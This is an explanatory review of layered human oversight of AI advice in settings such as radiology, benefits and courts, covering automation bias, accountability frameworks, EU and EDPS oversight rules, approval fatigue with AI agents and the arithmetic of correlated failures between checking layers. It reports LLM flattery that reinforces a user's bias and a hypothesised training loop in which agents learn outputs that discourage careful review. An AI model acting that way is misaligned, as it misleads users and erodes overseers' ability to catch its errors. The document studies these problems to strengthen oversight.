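# Layered human oversight of AI advice in high-stakes decisions: what the evidence supports

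## What is placed between AI advice and a decision

Layered human oversight means putting several safeguards, at least one of them a person, between AI advice and the decision it informs. AI advice is a recommendation, score or draft answer from an AI system that a person may accept, change or reject. Each safeguard is a layer, and together the layers form a stack. Layered oversight matters most in places like hospitals, benefit offices and courts, where a missed diagnosis, a refused claim or a needless detention is hard to undo.

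The hope behind layered human oversight is that AI systems and people make different mistakes, so each can catch some of the other's.

### One scan, from advice to follow-up

Consider a chest X-ray from a patient with a lasting cough. The case is invented, and a real stack may lack some of these parts or put them in another order. The image contains a small nodule, partly behind a rib, that could be an early cancer. An AI model trained on earlier X-rays processes the image and produces its advice: no suspicious nodule. The advice is wrong. (The opposite mistake, marking a harmless shadow as a nodule, costs the patient a needless scan or biopsy, and the same layers have to deal with it.)

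The advice next goes through a verification layer, an automatic check by rules, source look-up or another model, before any person sees it. Rules can confirm that the file shows a chest, that it belongs to this patient and that the exposure was adequate. A look-up can compare the advice with the report on the patient's previous X-ray. A second model can process the same image and flag any difference in its result. These checks are meant to catch errors that software can detect without weighing the whole case, such as a swapped file or an output that contradicts the record. The rules don't detect the missed nodule behind the rib, because nothing is wrong with the file. The second model catches it only if the rib does not mislead that model too. A shared failure occurs when the same features of a case mislead two layers, so that both miss the same error.

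The system then attaches a confidence score, a number that should reflect how likely the advice is to be right. Scores can be judged on calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of advice that is right, so that 80% of the answers given at 80% confidence are correct. Discrimination is how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones. If a model is right on 90% of X-rays and gives every one a score of 90%, its scores are perfectly calibrated, but staff can't use them to pick out the doubtful films because they don't discriminate at all. A score can only warn staff of a possible error, and the warning may be missing when they need it. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes how a usually reliable model may keep confidently predicting a low risk of malignancy when given an unfamiliar kind of input.

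Routing is the rule that decides which cases the system settles automatically and which go to a person. A hospital might let the software file every "no nodule" reading above 98% confidence and send the rest to a radiologist. Without such a rule, reviewers spend hours on easy X-rays while doubtful ones wait in the queue. But routing also means that wrong advice never reaches a person if the software is confident enough. If the software misses a nodule and reports 99% confidence, no radiologist will look at that X-ray.

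In human review, a person examines the advice before it takes effect and has the authority to overrule it. A radiologist, for example, can look behind a rib, recall that the patient smoked for thirty years and ask for another view. This layer should stop errors that take judgement or context to detect. Two rates describe how well it works. The catch rate is the share of wrong advice that a layer stops or corrects, and the false override rate is the share of right advice that a reviewer changes to something wrong. When most advice is right, even a small false override rate can undo much of the benefit of review. A reviewer who corrects 30 of 50 wrong readings has a catch rate of 60%. If the same reviewer also changes 19 of 950 right readings to wrong ones, the false override rate is only 2%, but the new errors offset nearly two thirds of the corrections.

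Monitoring comes after the decision. The hospital compares past advice and decisions with patients' biopsy results, later scans, and any cancers found a year later. This is too late to help the patient with the cough, but it can prevent repeated errors, for instance when a new scanner changes the look of the images and the model begins to miss nodules it used to find. Monitoring can miss errors in patients sent home, because the hospital learns the truth about them more slowly than about patients sent for a biopsy, or never learns it.

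### Where the idea came from

Engineers layered safeguards long before AI, an approach they call defence in depth. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Defense in Depth*, by its historian Thomas Wellock, traces the phrase to the First World War, when the French and German armies dug deep systems of connected trenches to prevent a breakthrough. The people responsible for safety at the wartime plutonium reactors in Hanford, Washington, borrowed the military language. Their "lines of defense" included trained operators, sealed fuel rods, shielding walls, backup cooling and power, and a last-resort shutdown device that would have destroyed the reactor to save the operators. In 1965 the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission applied the term "defense in depth" to civilian reactors in a letter to Congress, and it remained in use.

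*Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), by an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency, states the doctrine more fully. The group described five levels: preventing abnormal operation, detecting and controlling it, containing accidents with engineered safety systems, managing severe accidents, and emergency response outside the plant. Each level comes into play if the one before it fails. A failure at one level must not spread to the next, and the group named the independence of the levels as a key element in preventing this. Fires, floods and earthquakes get special attention because any of them could both cause an accident and disable the means of coping with it. The group also did not accept that having several levels justifies running a plant with one of them missing. The NRC's glossary entry, *Defense-in-depth*, likewise calls for independent and redundant layers,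 with exclusive reliance on none.

Layers of human oversight of AI advice start out less independent of one another than physical safety barriers do. A containment wall holds or fails regardless of what the operators believe, but a radiologist who has seen the model's reading may find it hard to judge the film as if they hadn't.

People in medicine know the idea mainly through James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester. Reason (2000), in *Human error*, observed that some defensive layers are engineered, such as alarms and automatic shutdowns, while others rely on people or procedures. He pictured each layer as a slice of Swiss cheese whose holes keep opening, shutting and moving. A hole in one slice usually does no harm, and an accident happens only when holes in many slices briefly line up. Reason attributed the holes to active failures and latent conditions. Active failures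 are slips, mistakes and rule violations by people in direct contact with the patient or system, such as a radiologist who clicks past a flagged film. Latent conditions are weaknesses that result from earlier decisions by designers and managers, such as understaffing, time pressure or an alarm that nobody trusts. They can lie dormant for years, but an organisation can find and fix them before anyone is harmed.

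*Good and bad reasons* (2020), a history of the Swiss cheese model and its critics, reports that the model took about ten years to develop, with direct influence from John Wreathall. The model can be read in two ways that matter for AI. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* describes holes that open and close at random and line up only by chance. Reason's own article fits this reading poorly, since he also wrote that mishaps fall into recurrent patterns and that the same circumstances can provoke similar errors whoever is involved. Every added slice helps if chance alone opens the holes, but another slice may add very little protection if one latent condition opens holes in several slices at once.

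Reason's scheme includes people among the slices. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, had already explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why that slice might be weak. She wrote mostly about process plants, with examples from flight decks. Designers, she argued, automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. Much of the rest is monitoring, which people do badly. Vigilance studies had found that after about half an hour, even a highly motivated person can no longer effectively watch a display on which very little happens. An alarm can take over the watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log does not help much either, because people can copy down figures without taking them in.

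Operators who seldom control the process by hand also lose skill at it, yet they have to take over when something has gone wrong and the work demands more skill than usual. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, in which people rarely need to step in, may require the greatest investment in training. She also pointed out that a plant installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than a person can, and then asks a person to confirm that it is making them well. She called this an impossible task, since the operator can judge only whether the results look acceptable.

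Much of this applies to the X-ray. If the model is good, its errors are rare, and looking for them is a vigilance task. If routing removes the easy films, the radiologist is left with the hard ones, and Bainbridge warned that losing the easy parts of a job can make the difficult parts more difficult. The fit is imperfect because her operators watched a continuous process, while a radiologist has the complete image on the screen. Her paper is also an argument based largely on earlier studies of industrial plants and cockpits, so it is a good guide to where trouble may arise in an AI stack but not to how much to expect.

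### Too much reliance and too little

Automation bias takes two forms, which Skitka named in *Automation*, a report for NASA. A commission error is following a wrong automated directive without checking it against other information, or despite information that contradicts it. For example, a radiologist might order a biopsy because the model marked a shadow, even though older films show that shadow unchanged for ten years. An omission error is failing to notice a problem because the aid did not detect it, as when a radiologist misses a nodule because the model did not mark it.

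One of Skitka's experiments illustrates why the bias is hard to see in overall results. Eighty students did a simulated flight task with 100 events to respond to. Half of them had a monitoring aid that failed to announce six of the events. These students knew that the aid could fail and that their gauges could not, but they missed an average of 2.4 of the six events, compared with 0.2 for the students without the aid. They still did better over the whole task, with 89 correct responses compared with 84. They estimated the aid's reliability at about 81%, when it was 94%, so people can apparently rely on a system without trusting it very much.

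*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports the same two errors in medicine, among people who prescribed drugs with the help of computer alerts. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* notes that automation bias is reportedly strongest when the machine classifies a case as normal. It also describes automation complacency, a related lapse in which people are least likely to catch errors when the system has been generally reliable, they have several tasks at once and their shift is ending. These conditions apply to the hidden nodule, which a good model marked normal at six in the evening.

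Under-reliance, the opposite fault, is rejecting or discounting AI advice that is right. A radiologist who has seen the model flag a dozen harmless shadows may dismiss the next flag, even though it marks a cancer. Correcting one fault can worsen the other, because a general instruction to be sceptical applies to good advice as well as bad.

Reviewers in a stack need to be able to tell right advice from wrong and act on the difference. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed how researchers measure this ability, which the field calls appropriate reliance. They argue that it differs from trust, which is an attitude, and from mere agreement with the system. A reviewer who accepts everything from a system that is right 94% of the time will also be right 94% of the time, but will catch none of the system's errors.

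To measure appropriate reliance, researchers often record what the person thought before the advice appeared. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out a scheme by Schemmer and colleagues with four outcomes:

| Person's first judgement | AI advice | Person's response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Keeps the judgement | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Changes it | Over-reliance, a form of automation bias |
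| Wrong | Right | Changes it | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Keeps the judgement | Incorrect self-reliance, a form of under-reliance |

All four rows start with one party right and the other wrong. None applies when the radiologist and the model both miss the nodule, which is the worst case for the patient.

### Better than what?

Whether a stack improves decisions depends on whether it is compared with the person alone, the AI alone, or the better of the two. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) call it augmentation when a person with AI does better than the person alone, and synergy when the combination beats both the person alone and the AI alone.

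In one experiment, participants had to detect fake hotel reviews. People alone were right 55% of the time, people with AI advice 69%, and the AI alone 73%. Per 1,000 reviews, that is 450 errors for people alone, 310 for people with AI advice and 270 for the AI alone. Anyone who saw only the first two figures would call the arrangement a success. It did improve on people alone, but it produced 40 more errors per 1,000 reviews than the AI alone, which was the better of the two at this task.

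The same researchers ran the same design with photographs of birds. The AI alone was again right 73% of the time, people alone 81%, and people with AI 90%, which is better than either alone. To explain this, Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesise that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust their own judgement over the AI's. The AI alone can be too easy a standard for judging the combination. In the bird task, people with AI could have beaten it by scoring 75% and still done worse than people without AI.

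A stack may still be worth using even if it performs worse than the better of the person and the AI working alone. Where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation, Vaccaro and colleagues accept that augmentation, meaning improvement over people alone, can be the useful measure. People also want more from a court than accuracy. But an organisation should know when it is accepting worse performance. The hotel result is not unusual. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), which pools experiments and updates automatically, found that people with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than the better of people and AI working separately.

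### What each kind of evidence can answer

There are several kinds of evidence about layered oversight, and a strong result of one kind can leave questions of another kind unanswered. For example, a verification layer that catches most errors on a benchmark (a fixed set of test cases with known answers) may change nothing in a clinic where staff ignore its flags.

| Kind of evidence | Question it can answer | What it leaves open |
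|---|---|---|
| Design papers and law | Which safeguards do designers propose and legislators require? | Whether the safeguards work |
| Theory | Given the error rates of the layers and their overlap, how should the stack perform? | Whether real layers fit the assumptions |
| Benchmark tests | How often does an automatic check catch wrong answers in a fixed set of cases? | What people do with the result |
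| Controlled experiments | Does a change in the advice or procedure alter what reviewers decide? | Whether reviewers act the same way at work |
| Pooled analyses | What is the average effect over many experiments, and what does it vary with? | Effects in settings that nobody has studied |
| Trials in working practice | Does a stack change decisions or outcomes in a real clinic or court? | Which layer made the difference, unless the trial varied them separately |
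| Records and case reports | What goes wrong in use, including things nobody thought to test? | How often it happens, and what would have happened without the stack |

Controlled experiments differ greatly from working practice. Raees and Papangelis classed the participants as novices in 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed, and Vaccaro and colleagues caution that the tasks and arrangements researchers choose may not represent AI systems in practical use. A radiologist knows far more about X-rays than a paid volunteer knows about fake hotel reviews, but also works long shifts with a queue of cases and interruptions from phone calls. Experiments on volunteers cannot show whether the difference in expertise or the difference in working conditions has the larger effect.

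## Published designs and legal rules, and what they rest on

There are many published designs for safeguards around AI advice, and European Union law will require some safeguards from December 2027. There is much less evidence that the designs improve decisions. Designers also use the word "layer" loosely. In one recent design the layers are duties that a person and a chatbot share, and in another they are responsibilities that fall to different companies and staff.

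### Five protections in one conversation

Jadad (2025), in *Making LLMs Reliable When It Matters Most*, set out to protect decisions that nobody can check in advance, such as whether to launch a company. Large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots, are risky advisers here, he argues, because their weaknesses feed those of the person. Suppose a founder is already attached to a plan. The model agrees with it, since training on people's preferences rewards agreeable answers, and then adds fluent detail that may have no basis in fact. Jadad treats the person and the model as partners, with duties in five layers:

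| Layer | What the partners are meant to do |
|---|---|
| Self-protection | Monitor their own typical faults, such as the person's attachment to money already spent or the model's flattery |
| Cross-protection | Keep their own faults from making the other's worse |
| Mutual protection | Challenge each other's reasoning, and persist against resistance |
| Relationship protection | Check at set intervals whether they have slid into false agreement |
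| Beneficiary protection | Consider who would suffer from a wrong decision, and set evidence requirements and stop rules accordingly |

Four prompts start the process. The longest, at about 4,000 words, describes the person's expertise, the faults to expect on both sides and the rules for working together, such as putting candour before comfort. A second turns those rules into commitments not to agree reflexively, hedge or ask bursts of questions instead of reasoning. A third tells the model how to resume after a break, because a new session starts without any of this, and the last sets out the business case. The model then has three to five exchanges to clear up misunderstandings before the person starts testing the five layers.

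Jadad found that the prompts produced the behaviour he wanted, which he calls the partnership state, but that it did not last under pressure. He therefore added a seven-step sequence under the name "calibration", which here has nothing to do with confidence scores. The person:

1. gives the model an overview of the framework;
2. reminds it of earlier sessions that went well;
3. repeats the 4,000-word prompt;
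4. lists the signs of a relapse and the agreed corrections;
5. contrasts examples of good and bad behaviour;
6. passes on first-person accounts from earlier sessions with the same family of models;
7. tests the model with missing information, ambiguity, time pressure and direct challenge.

Only the model's behaviour in these tests counts. A statement that it will behave well does not.

Stop rules apply both to single sessions and to the whole project. Every few exchanges in a session, the person checks for flattery, hedging or quick agreement and responds to any of these with a short correction such as "Challenge this directly." If the problem continues after three corrections, the session ends with a handover note for the next one. Before the project starts, the partners agree on what will halt it: a clear inconsistency, evidence against a key assumption, a visible conflict of values, or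 uncertainty that further analysis does not reduce.

All of this came from less than eight weeks' work in the autumn of 2025. Jadad, the only human partner, worked with seven LLMs on three simulated business cases: a one-person company worth a billion dollars, housing for older people on middle incomes, and an investment fund for ventures against loneliness. He judged the results qualitatively from his own dialogues with the models and did not compare outcomes. Five of the models showed the partnership state after the initial calibration; the other two seemed to need longer and to hold it less steadily. But he continued the sessions until the pair could maintain the state up to a final decision, so the finding that a pair can do this was partly built into the method. Jadad writes in the abstract that the approach "demonstrates" a partnership capable of preventing avoidable regret, but his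 description of the work under limitations, as single-author hypothesis generation, fits the evidence better.

The layers are also far from independent, because all five consist of the same person and the same model talking to each other. If both accept a wrong figure for the size of the market, nobody else is there to question it. The boundaries between layers also shift a little. In Jadad's main text, mutual protection means challenging each other's reasoning, but in his summary table it means monitoring the state of the partnership, which sounds much like relationship protection.

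Jadad lists nine hypotheses and the results that would refute them. The seventh is about whether the stack needs all five layers. To test it, he suggests removing one layer at a time on matched tasks, with evaluators who don't know which version they are judging. A layer would count as redundant if removing it did not increase the failures it should prevent. However, if two layers catch the same errors, both will seem redundant unless they are also removed together. For the fourth hypothesis, he proposes comparing people who use the full protocol, people who use the model without the protocol, and people who have no model. That experiment could show augmentation but not synergy, because it does not test the AI alone.

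A design paper can describe a proposal in enough detail for others to build it, and can make testable predictions. Only a comparison can show whether five layers work better than two, or than none. Some designers have published test results, including for Tiered Agentic Oversight, which passes medical cases up through tiers of AI agents, and for confidence cascades, which pass a case on when a model's confidence is low.

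### Four layers of responsibility

Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *LAAF*, reviewed the literature on who is accountable when an LLM's output contributes to harm. They searched five databases for work from January 2022 to March 2026, found 4,512 records and kept 122 studies, which they read alongside 12 regulatory documents and standards. From these they developed the Layered Accountability Architecture Framework (LAAF), which has four layers in order of distance from the model: provenance, application logic, human oversight, and governance and redress.

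In their worked example, a doctor asks an LLM application to summarise a patient's blood-thinner options. The provenance layer records which model and version produced the answer. In the application layer, software links each claim to a retrieved guideline, attaches an uncertainty score and withholds a warning that it cannot support with enough confidence. In the oversight layer, a named doctor overrules one unsupported sentence and records why. In the governance layer, the hospital logs the override. If a later audit finds that the software repeatedly withholds the same kind of point, the hospital changes the settings and offers redress to any affected patient.

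Chaturvedi and colleagues also show how software might pick out a doubtful answer. Suppose it puts the same clinical question to the model ten times and sorts the answers by meaning into groups of seven, two and one. Entropy, a measure of how widely the answers scatter, is then −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.80. Ten matching answers would give 0, and an even three-way split would give 1.10. A separate check compares the answer with a clinical guideline. If the guideline supports three of the answer's four claims, the score is 0.75. That is below a threshold of 0.85, so the software sends the answer to a person.

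Repeating a question does not expose an error that the model makes every time, and the guideline check works only if a guideline covers the case. Somebody also has to choose the threshold, which trades false alarms against missed errors, and LAAF requires a record of the reasons.

LAAF distinguishes ceremonial human review, in which the reviewer just signs off, from substantive review, in which the reviewer questions the evidence, the uncertainty and the reasoning. Substantive reviewers need sources, uncertainty information and clear criteria. Chaturvedi and colleagues found repeated warnings in the literature that review becomes ceremonial when reviewers have too much to do or when the text is fluent enough.

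An organisation may struggle to tell the two apart using the indicators LAAF suggests for the oversight layer, which include override rate and review time. The X-ray reviewer who corrects 30 of 50 wrong readings and changes 19 of 950 right ones overrides 49 readings in 1,000, or 4.9%. A reviewer who corrects 49 of the 50 wrong readings and changes no right ones has the same override rate. The hospital has to know which readings were wrong to distinguish between these reviewers.

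The studies behind LAAF provide the weakest evidence for its human layers. Developers already use source retrieval and logging as standard practice, but researchers have tested human oversight mostly in simulations, even though legal duties are most detailed for human oversight. On the reviewers' own quality scale, 28 of the 122 studies scored high, 71 scored medium and 23 were classed as conceptual only. Chaturvedi and colleagues describe LAAF as a synthesis "rather than a validated artefact" and do not claim that it is effective. They found no validation in deployment for any of the fourteen other frameworks they compared either.

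LAAF is designed for accountability, so even a successful validation would not show whether it improves decisions. A hospital could log every step, name every reviewer and compensate every injured patient, and still miss as many nodules as before.

### What the EU AI Act requires, and from when

Legislators postponed the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems just before 2 August 2026, so Chaturvedi and colleagues are wrong to write that the duties have applied since that date. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in the Official Journal on 24 July, sets two new dates. The duties apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that count as high-risk because of their use, such as hiring, decisions on benefits or remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to systems in products that other EU laws already regulate. An X-ray model sold as a medical device would normally belong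 to the second group.

The legislators attributed the delay to late technical standards for companies and late national arrangements for assessing compliance. The duties do not apply to a system already on the market before the relevant date unless its design changes significantly afterwards. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. So nobody can yet observe how complying with the oversight duty affects decisions.

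The postponement left the wording of that duty alone. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text as of July 2026, a high-risk system's design must allow people to oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, can build in safeguards, specify safeguards for the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) to put in place, or do both. The safeguards must be in proportion to the system's risks, autonomy and context. The people who oversee it must be able to:

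- understand its capacities and limits well enough to monitor it and detect anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure.

Article 14 names a psychological bias, which is unusual for a law, but it requires only that overseers be aware of it. Skitka's students knew that their monitoring aid could fail, and it still misled them. Article 14 also sets no minimum catch rate or maximum false override rate. An inspector can confirm that a stop button exists, but whether oversight is "effective" depends on how people use it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) identifies effective oversight as a requirement that traditional compliance testing cannot easily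 address.

Article 14 comes closest to requiring layers of human oversight in its rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on camera to a database. The deployer may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. A false match can do great harm in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, but the rule does not apply there if EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

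The protection this rule gives depends largely on the word "separately", which the article does not define. Two officers who look at the match without knowing each other's verdict give more protection than a second officer who countersigns the first one's form. Even so, both may be looking at the same blurred image next to the same suggested face. If the likeness is good, they may both make the same mistake as the system, and the second officer's check then adds little protection.

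### The European Data Protection Supervisor's guidance

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, sets a higher standard. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) defines oversight as effective only if it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, for example by preventing harm. The document is guidance and offers no legal interpretation. Much of it lists assumptions that the EDPS considers mistaken and illustrates each with a case. It continues a line of criticism that includes Ben Green's 2022 review of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms.

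People can't always use a power to override that they have on paper, though oversight designs may assume they can. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much support they got. Advisers could overrule it, but they had too many clients, too little training and no clear guidelines, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

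Reviewers also don't always have a reason to protect the people affected. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, a system compared tax records with the income that welfare recipients had reported, and discrepancies often led to debt notices. Staff could have stopped wrong notices, but management rewarded volume over accuracy, and many staff processed notices without proper review.

The EDPS is also wary of explanations. It cites a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients in written cases. When wrong advice came with a limited but easily understood explanation, the clinicians chose less accurately. The EDPS still recommends that systems give a clear rationale and a confidence score with their outputs. Designers therefore have the difficult task of working out whether an explanation will expose an error or make it more convincing.

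Such cases show that a failure can happen, and they are useful for finding causes that no engineer would have listed, such as a manager who dislikes overrides. They can't show how common the failure is, because the EDPS picked them as illustrations. Some involve automated systems without AI, which the EDPS deliberately includes.

The EDPS takes four conditions for effective oversight from work by Sterz and colleagues. Reviewers need a means to intervene, enough information to evaluate the system's decisions, real freedom to overrule it, and intentions that fit the role. These conditions are necessary, so layered oversight that lacks one of them should fail, but they are not sufficient. A radiologist who meets all four can still miss a nodule behind a rib.

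In May 2026 the EDPS turned the guidance into a self-assessment for EU institutions. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) includes the following measures, among others:

- independent oversight of high-stakes decisions by more than one person, with a procedure for settling disagreements;
- a maximum workload for each shift, and "cool-down" periods for people who make demanding decisions;
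- periodic tests of how staff decide without the system;
- false anomalies, planted to see whether staff notice them;
- records of every override, and audits of a sample of decisions, for example 10%.

An institution could act on most of the EDPS checklist within months. But the EDPS gives no figures for how much any item helps, so an office that can afford only three items can't tell from the checklist which to choose. The checklist is also not a test of legal compliance.

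The EDPS adds that an organisation should not put a system into production if it needs frequent human intervention to work correctly. The advice is sound, but organisations that follow it run into Bainbridge's vigilance problem, because their reviewers will seldom have anything to correct. Planted anomalies and practice without the system are partly attempts to cope with this problem.

### When reviewing wears out the reviewer

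LAAF assumes that a person reviews a single output before anyone acts on it. It does not fit AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps and use software tools, because an agent may complete an action before anyone reviews it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that current agent designs undermine the oversight they call for.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing an agent makes people worse at overseeing it. The user who wants the work done also has to approve the agent's actions, and the agent produces plans, intermediate results and permission requests faster than anyone can study them. Users begin to approve without paying close attention, a habit known as approval fatigue. Like Bainbridge's operators, they also lose the skill and the grasp of the situation that they would need to raise a good objection.

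Mitchell and colleagues describe a further risk in training. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success, a tired user's quick approval rewards whatever the agent has just produced. Later versions may then offer more confident summaries and plans that are easier to skim, which discourages careful review even more, without anyone intending it. Mitchell and colleagues call this loop "potential", and they explain how it could happen but don't measure it.

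The evidence for lost skill is stronger than that but indirect. Some of it comes from people who used AI to do a task, such as writing an essay, and not from people who reviewed AI advice. Research on experienced software developers who oversaw coding agents is more relevant. The developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Those shortcuts are worrying in a reviewer, but they do not show that the developers had once been more careful. To show a decline, researchers would have to follow the same reviewers over months and measure the share of errors they catch.

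Mitchell and colleagues propose remedies in six areas:

| Area | Examples |
|---|---|
| Strategic friction | Users record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation |
| Decision design | The agent asks for approval only where judgement matters, and presents related actions together |
| Behavioural monitoring | The organisation tracks whether review times shrink while approval rates stay the same, and plants known errors |
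| Training and exercises | Staff regularly do the task without AI |
| Workload and scheduling | Breaks, rotation between tasks, and shifts |
| Role design | Reviewers have the right expertise, gain nothing from approving, and have no volume targets |

Recording a view first is an example of cognitive forcing, a procedure that makes reviewers think for themselves. Mitchell and colleagues want organisations to combine several of the remedies. They point out that breaks, rotation, planted errors and audits have a particular advantage because they do not rely on the reviewer's judgement in the moment, so they can still work when that judgement is failing. Nuclear engineers argue for independent levels for the same reason, since one level can still work when another fails.

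Mitchell and colleagues also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, and that agents are changing too fast for users to catch up. This weakens the analogy but doesn't establish that reviewers fail to adapt. They partly agree with a second objection, that better explanations and logs will solve the problem, but reply that no interface prevents fatigue after a long session of approvals, and that explanations can be wrong or invite too much trust.

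They concede that the remedies have drawbacks. Early evidence suggests that users may dislike systems that curb over-reliance, and monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance that an employer could use for other purposes. A measure can also become less useful once people know they are judged by it. For example, a reviewer who learns that quick approvals look bad can leave the window open longer. Tests with planted errors are harder to game, because the organisation already knows the right answers and can count how many errors the reviewer catches.

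## The arithmetic of several checks in a row

People who argue for adding a layer of checking often start by multiplying miss rates. If one inspector misses 30% of faulty components, a second inspector of equal skill should miss 30% of those, leaving 9%, and a third would reduce that to 2.7%. Cymek (2024) gives this calculation in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, but warns that it holds only if the inspectors work completely independently, which people who check the same thing rarely do.

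Two layers fail independently if learning that the first has missed an error does not change the chance that the second will miss it too. Having reviewers work separately doesn't guarantee this, since a rib can hide the same nodule from two radiologists.

### Why hard cases spoil the multiplication

Software engineers worked out the mathematics in the 1980s. They hoped to make software for systems such as flight control very reliable by having separate teams write versions of the same program and running them all. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, proved that unless every input is equally difficult, such versions will on average fail together more often than multiplying their failure rates would predict, even if the teams work in complete isolation.

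In this theory, an input's difficulty is the share of all the programs teams might write that would fail on it. If 20% would fail, the chance that two programs picked at random both fail is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. Over many inputs, the chance of a double failure is the average of these squares, which equals the square of the average difficulty plus the variance in difficulty across inputs. Multiplying the average failure rates leaves out the variance, so it makes the system look safer than it is whenever difficulty varies.

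Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the result to versions that teams write by different methods, each with its own pattern of difficulty. Their equation carries over to two layers that check AI advice:

Chance that both layers miss an error = (first layer's average miss rate × second layer's average miss rate) + covariance of the two miss rates across cases

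The covariance is positive if errors that are hard for one layer to catch tend to be hard for the other. It is zero if an error's difficulty for one layer is unrelated to its difficulty for the other, and negative if errors that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other.

Take two layers that each miss 10% of easy errors and 70% of hard ones, with equal numbers of both:

| | Easy errors | Hard errors | All errors |
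|---|---|---|---|
| First layer misses | 10% | 70% | 40% |
| Second layer misses | 10% | 70% | 40% |
| Both miss | 1% | 49% | 25% |

The true figure is 25%, which is the 16% from multiplying the averages plus nine percentage points from the covariance. The second layer does worse than its average because the first has already removed most of the easy errors. Seven in eight of the errors that reach the second layer are hard, and it misses 62.5% of all the errors that reach it. A third layer of the same kind would leave 17% of the original errors, compared with about 6% from multiplying the averages.

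Suppose instead that the second layer missed 70% of the easy errors and 10% of the hard ones. Both layers would then miss only 7% of errors, fewer than if their misses were independent. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, accept that this can happen but see no way to justify assuming it in a real application. They recommend layers that work by different methods, since even a partial difference in which errors each layer tends to miss reduces the number that both miss. For AI advice, that favours adding a second model with different training, or a look-up in patient records, over asking the same model twice. However, a very different layer that is also much less accurate can leave more errors missed by both than a second copy of the good layer would.

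The best-known experiment on this is by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, whose results Littlewood and colleagues recount. Programmers wrote 27 versions of one program, and the researchers ran a million test cases on each. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. This reduced the benefit of redundancy, but groups of three that decided by majority vote were still on average about ten times as reliable as single versions. Some groups did worse than some single versions.

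Majority voting makes errors more likely on inputs that most programs get wrong. Eckhardt and Lee describe inputs on which 60% of programs fail. A majority of three randomly chosen programs gets such an input wrong 65% of the time, and a majority of five gets it wrong 68% of the time. A panel of AI models that votes on a diagnosis would have the same problem with any case that most of them get wrong.

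### When a quick review adds errors

A reviewer can do more harm by overriding right answers than good by catching wrong ones. Suppose an AI system gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong. An automatic checker flags 70 of the wrong answers and 90 of the right ones for careful examination. The other 840 answers, 30 wrong and 810 right, go to a person for a quick review.

With a false override rate of 1%, that person adds about 8 errors. If they catch 60% of the 30 existing errors, they remove 18, and the total falls to about 20. If they catch only 20%, they remove 6, and the total rises to about 32.

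The break-even point follows directly. The review removes 30 × the catch rate and adds 810 × the false override rate, so it reduces errors only if:

Catch rate ÷ false override rate > right answers ÷ wrong answers = 810 ÷ 30 = 27

At a false override rate of 1%, the reviewer must catch more than 27% of the errors. The X-ray reviewer described earlier had a catch rate of 60% and a false override rate of 2%, so the ratio of the first to the second is 30. That reviewer would barely be worth having here, removing 18 errors and adding about 16.

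Better models and better checkers both raise the bar, because they leave fewer errors for the reviewer to find among roughly as many right answers to spoil. In this table the checker flags 10% of right answers throughout:

| Situation before the quick review | Wrong answers | Right answers | Ratio the reviewer must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checker | 100 | 900 | 9 |
| Checker flags 70% of errors | 30 | 810 | 27 |
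| Same checker, model with half as many errors | 15 | 855 | 57 |
| Original model, checker flags 90% of errors | 10 | 810 | 81 |
| Better model and better checker | 5 | 855 | 171 |

In the last row, even a reviewer who catches every error does more harm than good if they change more than about 0.6% of the right answers. Bainbridge expected people to get worse at monitoring as automation improved. But by this arithmetic, even a reviewer whose skill stays the same can go from useful to harmful just because the earlier layers got better. Among the 160 flagged answers, the ratio is only 90 ÷ 70, or about 1.3, so almost any competent reviewer will help.

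The rule treats all errors as equally harmful, which they often aren't. If a missed cancer does ten times as much harm as a needless scan, and the reviewer's false overrides lead only to needless scans, the bar of 27 drops to 2.7. Accounting for the reviewer's time raises it again.

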